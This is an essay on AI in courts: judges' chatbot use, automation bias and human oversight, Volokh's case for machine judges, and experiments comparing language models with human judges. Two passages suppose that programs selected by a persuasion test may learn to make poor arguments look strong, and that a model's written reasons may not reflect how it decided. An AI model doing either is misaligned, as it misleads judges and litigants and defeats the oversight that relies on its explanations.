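In nearly 60 percent of the prompts in the chat logs, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked the program to assess the right decision, produce the reasoning, or write an opinion or order without much guidance. Italy's statute reserves assessing the right decision to the judge, and Quebec's guidelines advise against all three uses.

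These figures count only prompts. A judge who asks a chatbot how it would decide a case may ignore the answer or sign it unread, and the logs don't record which.

Districts with more trained judges resolved more cases, about 6 percent more at the median level of exposure. Appeals did not increase. That is reassuring about obvious mistakes, but a party who doesn't know that a chatbot supplied the reasoning can't appeal on that ground. It is also too early to know how many judgments higher courts will reverse. The experiment did not test how often judges accepted wrong advice.

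Worledge and colleagues tested this with 66 law students instead of judges. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 debt files from Los Angeles, with up to ten minutes for each. Half of the reviews were done with a language-model assistant, which indicated whether the file met each requirement and linked its answer to highlighted passages in the documents.

The students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often on the average requirement and took about 26 percent less time. They were especially good at spotting creditors who asked for more than they had originally claimed, catching 94 percent of these files, compared with 61 percent for the students working alone. There were only 18 such files.

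Users caught most of the assistant's mistakes. On each requirement, however, they accepted wrong advice in a few files on a point that unassisted students had got right. The gains from good advice outweighed these losses.

The students' task was unusually easy to check. If the assistant reports that the last payment was on December 4, 2022, the user can click on the highlighted line and read the date. A judge who gets a model's opinion on whether Novak's neighbour is telling the truth has no such line to read. To check the opinion, the judge has to weigh the evidence, which takes as long as deciding without the model.

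Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time students needed by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This weakens the case for permitting summaries in court to save time, though newer models may do better.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

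Ben Green, the best-known critic of rules that require a human decision, examined 41 policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), including laws, official guidance and documents on two disputed risk tools. He argues that these policies assume people can correct an algorithm's mistakes, when most of the evidence suggests people can't do so reliably.

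Some policies restrict only "solely" automated decisions and are easy to evade. Others rely on a person's discretion, but people often reject an algorithm's good advice and accept its bad advice. A third group requires "meaningful" oversight by someone who understands the tool and considers all the other information. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

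His second criticism is that such rules can do harm. An agency that would otherwise have to abandon an unreliable tool can keep it by promising that a human will catch the errors. If the human misses one, a front-line official gets blamed instead of the people who bought the tool. Green's example is the *Loomis* ruling, which warned about COMPAS and relied on judges' discretion. He thinks an agency should improve or stop using a tool that needs frequent overrides to be safe.

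Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's finding that judges don't over-rely on risk scores only partly answers whether the human really decides. Green already accepted that American judges often depart from the advice, but he objected that they usually make poor decisions when they do. The study of 62 judges supports him.

The Los Angeles experiment is a better reply. On six of the seven requirements, students working with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone or students working without it, though the advantage over the assistant was not statistically significant. People can evidently oversee some tools well when they can check the advice quickly. This is evidence against a general claim that oversight fails, but not against Green's demand that an agency produce such evidence before relying on oversight.

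The other defence of a human decision is that the law gave the judge the power to decide. Green's argument doesn't refute this defence, but legislators who rely on it shouldn't also promise that the judge will catch the program's errors.

Green would replace the present rules with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval. Under this rule, Wisconsin would have had to show that COMPAS improved judges' decisions before giving judges its scores. The proposal seems sensible, but it has not been tried, and a committee could approve a weak justification as carelessly as a busy judge approves a draft.

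### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

Requiring the judge to decide before seeing the tool's answer is a popular idea, and Shenzhen's judges already work in that order. Agudo and colleagues tested the idea on 150 laypeople in Spain. Each read three criminal cases with witness statements and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system also rated each case, and in the last case its rating contradicted the evidence.

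In that case, 66.2 percent of the people who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 36.8 percent of those who had already seen it. But the advantage shrank once the first group saw the rating and could revise their answers. Only 43.2 percent of them were then right, compared with 34.2 percent of those who had seen the rating from the start, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Few people in either group fully agreed with the AI's wrong rating, but many chose "medium", as if compromising between the witnesses and the AI.

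Withholding the advice also has a drawback. When the AI was right, people who saw its rating first did much better than those who had not yet seen it. The participants were not judges, and Liu and Li's experiment with Chinese judges gave mixed evidence on whether it helps to decide before seeing the advice. Quebec's checklist suggests keeping a record of the judge's first view. This might help if she also had to explain any change, but none of these studies tested that.

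The studies also didn't test whether people use advice better when they have to give reasons, although courts rely heavily on that requirement. Albright's findings suggest that if judges had to explain only their departures from the tool, as some Chinese courts require, they would follow it more often. Requiring them to explain every decision would avoid that imbalance.

More time per case probably helps, but the evidence is indirect. In the Los Angeles experiment, students working without AI rejected 73 percent of the files with the most serious defects, while the court had let through all six in its sample. The students had up to ten minutes per file instead of about four, but they also had a checklist, fresh training and only 12 files to review. An experiment that varied only the time would show how much of the difference the extra minutes account for. Green has noted that people who oversee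 algorithms often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

Training has better support. In Pakistan, judges who took the JudgeGPT course used the chatbot more for improving and summarising text, and less for open legal questions, where it is more likely to invent an answer. Links to the source documents look promising too, but every student with the Los Angeles assistant had them, so the experiment couldn't measure their separate effect. The AI Act's Article 14 requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interpret and override its output, but Green's evidence suggests that this alone won't make them good overseers.

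Audits of how often people agree with an algorithm are inexpensive but easy to misread. A rate of 97 percent, as in Catalonia, is a good reason to investigate, but a lower rate doesn't prove that judges are deciding carefully. Judges Baker and Clark both agreed with the algorithm 70 percent of the time, yet Clark got 24 more decisions right than Baker.

A court could withhold the advice in a random share of cases, as in Dane County, to see how often judges would have agreed with the tool anyway. It could also put some deliberately wrong recommendations into files from closed cases and give those files to its judges as an exercise. The share they caught would directly measure whether they notice the tool's mistakes, and no real party would be harmed by the ones they missed.

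## Would a more accurate machine change the answer?

Courts and legislatures have given many reasons not to let a tool decide alone, though one could argue that it should if most judges do worse when they override it. Some of these reasons depend on faults that engineers may one day fix, while others would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes.

### A program that beats the average judge

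Suppose a court tests a program on 1,000 old burglary cases in which the truth came out later, for instance because somebody confessed. Given the same evidence, human judges reach the right verdict in 900 cases on average, and the program in 970. The program's code is public, and it explains every verdict, including which evidence made the difference. Peter Novak, the invented burglar, objects to being tried by this program.

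The table lists the main objections from earlier cases and rules.

| Objection | Who raised it | Would the better program remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors and invented citations | Quebec Superior Court | Mostly |
| Secret methods | Loomis | Yes |
| Errors that fall more heavily on one group | ProPublica | Partly |
| A score describes a group, not a person | Loomis | Partly |
| Only the designated judge may decide | Colombia's Constitutional Court | No, but a new law could |
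| Whoever decides must answer for the ruling | China's Supreme People's Court | No |
| Whoever decides must hear the parties | Quebec Superior Court | Disputed |
| The reasons must be the judge's own | The appeal judges in Esquel | Disputed |

A more accurate tool would reduce the dispute over race but not end it. Fewer people would be harmed by the conflict between making ratings equally reliable for each race and making errors equally common, but only a perfect tool would avoid that conflict. The objection about groups would also weaken, because a program that reads the whole file can consider the flickering street lamp as well as Novak's age and record. It would still generalise from past cases, as judges do.

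The thought experiment of a more accurate machine works best for questions of fact, which later evidence, such as a confession, can sometimes settle. No such evidence can show what sentence a defendant should have received, so a court can't count how often a program gets sentences right. It can only compare the program's sentences with those that judges impose or approve of.

### Volokh's case for machine judges

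Volokh (2019) makes one of the strongest cases for letting such a program decide. In *Chief Justice Robots*, he argues that people should judge a machine by its output and not by how it works inside. In his view, if its opinions are sound, it doesn't matter whether it really follows rules or feels compassion.

He proposes a contest in which a panel, perhaps of retired judges, reads opinions by the program and about ten human judges without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do. It doesn't have to match the best judges, since there aren't enough of them for every courtroom. Fact-finding needs a different test, in which the contestants study recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know the truth.

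Volokh would start with a program that drafts opinions for judges. If the judges almost never had to change its drafts, he would promote it to judge, much as a law firm stops checking every brief by an associate who has become a partner. Businesses could agree to try machine arbitrators before courts use machine judges.

He expects machine judges to be cheaper and faster, and to be free of a human judge's friendships and career ambitions. They would also be easier to test for prejudice. A tester can give a program the same case twice and change only the defendant's race, but a human judge would remember the first version.

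Research on human judges supports him. In SupraLegem's figures, French judges differed widely in expulsion cases, and Wills, a psychologist, notes that even professional judges can be swayed by the order in which they receive evidence. If Novak's verdict depends partly on whether his sister testified before or after the neighbour, he shouldn't want to keep that human quality.

However, the persuasion test selects programs for their ability to persuade, so they may become good at making poor arguments look strong. Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting manipulation, but their experience is with the kinds human lawyers use, and a program may use others.

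The comparison with a law firm is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a new partner's mistakes affect only her own clients, while one program might be used in every courtroom in the country. Volokh himself treats hacking and unexpected glitches as the most serious practical concerns.

### Language models take the judges' tests

Two experiments on American federal judges have since come close to Volokh's contest. The first used a real war crimes appeal. A general had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the judges had to decide whether this was a crime if he hadn't specifically directed his help towards the atrocities. The experimenters varied whether a precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant was sympathetic. Thirty-one judges took part, followed later by 91 law students.

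In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the same case 25 times in each of the four versions. When precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, but only about 40 percent of the judges did. When he was unsympathetic, GPT-4o upheld it 24 times out of 25, and every judge upheld it. The judges' answers depended heavily on how sympathetic the defendant was, which the experimenters considered legally irrelevant. The students, like GPT-4o, mostly followed the precedent.

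Posner and Saran tried to make the model decide more like a judge. They told it that sympathy influences real judges, and separately asked it to adopt legal realism, the view that judges should depart from formal law when justice or policy requires it. As a realist, the model still upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction and added policy arguments for doing so. When they asked it to assess the trial court as a scholar, sympathy did affect its answer, but it became more willing to endorse the sympathetic defendant's conviction, the opposite of what the judges had done.

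The experiment was small, with about eight judges per version. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so judges could lawfully reject it. The long documents didn't fit into one request, so GPT-4o read its own summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment.

In the second experiment, 61 federal judges had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. A passenger was badly hurt, and a court put her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap. Half the versions of the case took place in a Wyoming court, which must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The others took place in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both parties lived.

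Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, ran the case 200 times on GPT-5 and also tried other models:

| Who decided | Share of decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Human judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

There were only two possible answers, so the judges did about as well as random guessing. Newer models have come out since the two that scored perfectly, and there is little reason to expect the newer ones to do worse on a problem like this.

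### Were the judges wrong?

Posner and Saran doubt that every departure was a mistake. South Dakota's standard lists several connections that a court should consider. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all there, which seems a defensible reading of the standard.

Wyoming's rule is much clearer. If each version of the case counts equally, the published figures imply that judges followed the law about 77 percent of the time in Wyoming and 45 percent in South Dakota. The models with perfect scores therefore led by about 23 points on the clear rule, instead of 48. The figures are rough because only about eight judges saw each version, but if judges misapply a clear rule about a quarter of the time, Volokh still has a serious argument.

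The judges' departures from the law also had a pattern. Only 31 percent applied the Kansas cap, although the law, as the experimenters understood it, required it in 46 percent of their cases. They may have thought it unjust to deny a disfigured woman two-thirds of her compensation. Whether that makes them worse judges than GPT-5 depends on what one thinks judges are for, and a better model can't settle that. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a lecture in which Posner pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges.

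GPT-4.1's result shows the different problem of uniform error. It applied the law of the state where both people lived in every case, which was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming. A court system that relied on it would have decided every Wyoming case wrongly in the same way. Human judges who make mistakes at least disagree with each other, which gives an appeal court a reason to review the issue. Once someone notices a uniform error, however, one correction fixes it everywhere.

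Another 2026 study, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, tested models on sentencing. Every model came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. The study treats this as a sign of greater accuracy, but that inference is shaky because the average may not be the right sentence. Suppose five judges would give Novak 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 months. The average is 12, and the judges miss it by 3.6 months on average, while a program that gives him 14 misses it by 2. But if the right sentence is 8 months, the program is wrong by 6 months and the judges by an average of 4.8.

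The program does have the advantage of consistency. Two burglars with identical cases could get 6 months and 18 months depending on which of the five judges they had, while the program would give both 14 months.

### Judge Newsom asks about a trampoline

Some judges want a machine's help with only one part of judging. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), Kevin Newsom, a judge on a U.S. federal appeals court, had to consider whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He asked language models what the word ordinarily means and described the exercise in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result. The outcome of the case didn't depend on the answer. Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he asked language models what "physically restrained" means.

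Newsom reasoned that models learn from vast amounts of text and so may capture how people normally use words. In *Snell*, he wrote that it "no longer strikes me as ridiculous" to think ChatGPT might be useful for this (quoted in Scher 2026). Kieffaber (2025) calls the concurrence the legal equivalent of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, but Newsom's proposal was more modest than that. He later sat on a Harvard Law School panel that agreed judges shouldn't surrender the decision to a model.

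Scher asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the legal text in eight appeals was ambiguous, and its answer differed from the court's in four. The sample was very small, and the model is now old. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that models' interpretations were unstable and often differed from those of ordinary people. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object to treating a model's answers as empirical evidence of what a legal text means.

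A better model could overcome the objections about stability and fit, since researchers can compare its answers with surveys of real speakers. But greater accuracy wouldn't settle how much ordinary usage should count. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 80 percent of people would call Novak's attached garage part of a dwelling. The judge must still decide whether the legislature meant "dwelling" in the everyday sense or wanted to protect people asleep in their homes. In the second case, the missing door between garage and house may matter more than the 80 percent figure.

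### Novak's remaining objections

Novak's best argument is still that the law gave a judge the power to convict him. Better software doesn't affect this argument, but a change in the law could. Volokh accepts that the U.S. Constitution contemplates human judges, and says machine judges would need an amendment with broad support. Colombia's Constitutional Court left room for a similar change, and even China's top court could rewrite its policy.

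Legislators who wanted to make that change would have to decide who controls the program. A minister who dislikes how courts treat protesters can't easily replace every judge, but might be able to order an update to the program. The principle of the natural judge is meant to prevent such steering. Legislators could reduce the danger by fixing and publishing each version before the cases arrive, as German courts do with their plans for assigning cases.

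*Answering for the result* is harder to replace. An appeal court could correct the program's verdicts, and the state could compensate the people it wrongly convicted. The official who approved the program could also answer for its error rate, whereas no one answers for the error rate of human judges today. But no one would have decided that Novak, in particular, was guilty, so no one could explain or regret that decision. Volokh regards a judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means to good rulings, and if he is right, Novak has lost nothing of value. Someone who thinks that only a person who takes responsibility may send another person to prison will disagree, however accurate the program is.

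The retired British judge Lord Sumption, who emphasises what happens in the hearing, wrote in June 2026 that AI cannot empathise with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies", as quoted in Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. Volokh argues, by contrast, that litigants need a compassionate judgment, which need not come from a compassionate judge, and that the panel in his contest could score opinions for compassion too.

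A hearing gives Novak a chance to change the result by telling his story, and it makes another person listen to him before punishing him. Volokh's answer deals only with the first benefit, which a good program would also provide. If Novak values having a person listen for its own sake, no program can provide that, although a judge who reads emails during his testimony doesn't provide it either.

### Whose reasons are they?

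The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira makes the strongest claim about reasons in *The AI Judge*, whose abstract appeared on Legal Theory Blog (2026). He argues that giving reasons is part of what makes a ruling an exercise of judicial power, and that a court can bind the parties only if a human judge has written a justification for the particular case and can defend it. A statistical system, he says, produces correlations and not reasons about the case, however accurate it is overall.

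That last step applies better to a COMPAS score than to a language model. A score of seven contains no information about the street lamp, but a language model can write a page about it. The remaining objection is that the page may have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. In his lecture, Posner listed this as one of three obstacles to replacing judges.

Volokh replies that human judges, too, often can't say with confidence why they believed one witness over another, and that their written reasons are explanations they hope will persuade. If only the stated reasons are open to review, as the Chubut tribunal sees it, a good machine explanation would arguably be enough.

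Here a better machine might do better than a judge. Novak's lawyer could run the program again without the neighbour's testimony and see whether the verdict changed, a test nobody can run on a judge. If the program had listed that testimony as decisive and the verdict stayed the same, its explanation would be false. So it seems that a better machine could overcome the objection that its stated reasons aren't its real ones, but could not satisfy De Oliveira's demand for a human author.

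### Is there a right to a human decision?

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examined whether people should have a general right to have a human make the state's decisions about them. He considered the accuracy of decisions across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the worry that machine decisions aren't properly reasoned or individual, and harm to others. He concluded that none of these justifies a general right. As The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises his argument, people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

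Huq's argument covers all kinds of government decisions, but it is more convincing for a parking permit than for a burglary trial. It mostly shifts the burden of proof, so a legislature defending human judges has to explain which interest those judges serve in the kind of case at issue. It doesn't show that a machine may decide a case that a constitution assigns to a judge.

Others accept part of this argument but draw different conclusions. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, finds that the European version of this right has failed both to ensure accuracy and to protect dignity, and wants the law to strengthen people's own agency instead of relying on human involvement. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the argument that machines should decide because humans are flawed, since deciding about people involves emotional and moral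 considerations. They are right that a list of judges' failings doesn't show that a program would do better. But Posner and Saran compared the two directly, so the missing evidence is starting to appear for narrow legal questions.

Smith, Howard and Edezhath propose a more practical approach in *Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging*, a paper on due process announced on Legal Theory Blog (2026). They look for the points in a court's work where a high-performing model would not violate due process, rather than asking whether AI may judge. This fits how most of the rules already work. Novak would still get his hearing if a program checked the deadlines in his file, but he might lose it if a program decided whether to believe his sister.

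### Do people think machine judging is fair?

Sumption also predicted that people won't accept an adverse decision from a machine as readily as one from a human. The Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, raised a similar worry in February 2026, when it commented on a trial judge who had told a newspaper about using AI in his work. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), the court warned that the public must not get the impression that judges outsource their judgment.

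Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested this kind of claim in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2023). In two experiments, people read about legal proceedings and rated those before human judges as fairer than those before AI judges. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and a decision they could understand, and an AI judge that offered both could come close to a human judge who offered neither. But human judges can also offer both, so a court that already holds proper hearings would still lose some perceived fairness by switching to AI judges.

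People seemed to prefer humans in good part because they believed humans were more accurate and thorough. If so, much of that preference might disappear once people saw that Novak's program got 970 cases right and the judges got 900.

Research outside the courts suggests that explanations help less reliably. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), British participants read about automated decisions with different styles of explanation. The style mattered mainly when participants could compare several, which a litigant with one case can't do. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) found that whether an algorithm decided in people's favor affected their fairness ratings even more than learning that it was strongly biased against particular groups.

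That makes it important to ask the losing side, but people who only imagine losing in an online survey have nothing at stake. Even if Sumption's prediction is right today, it may be wrong in twenty years, because people get used to new technology. Volokh cites American polls in which approval of in vitro fertilisation rose from 26 percent in 1969 to 60 percent in 1978, the year of the first birth.

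Even then, a high fairness rating would be weak evidence that Novak had been treated fairly. A program could let him speak for an hour, thank him, and explain the verdict in clear, friendly language, and he might well leave satisfied even though nothing he said had affected the verdict.
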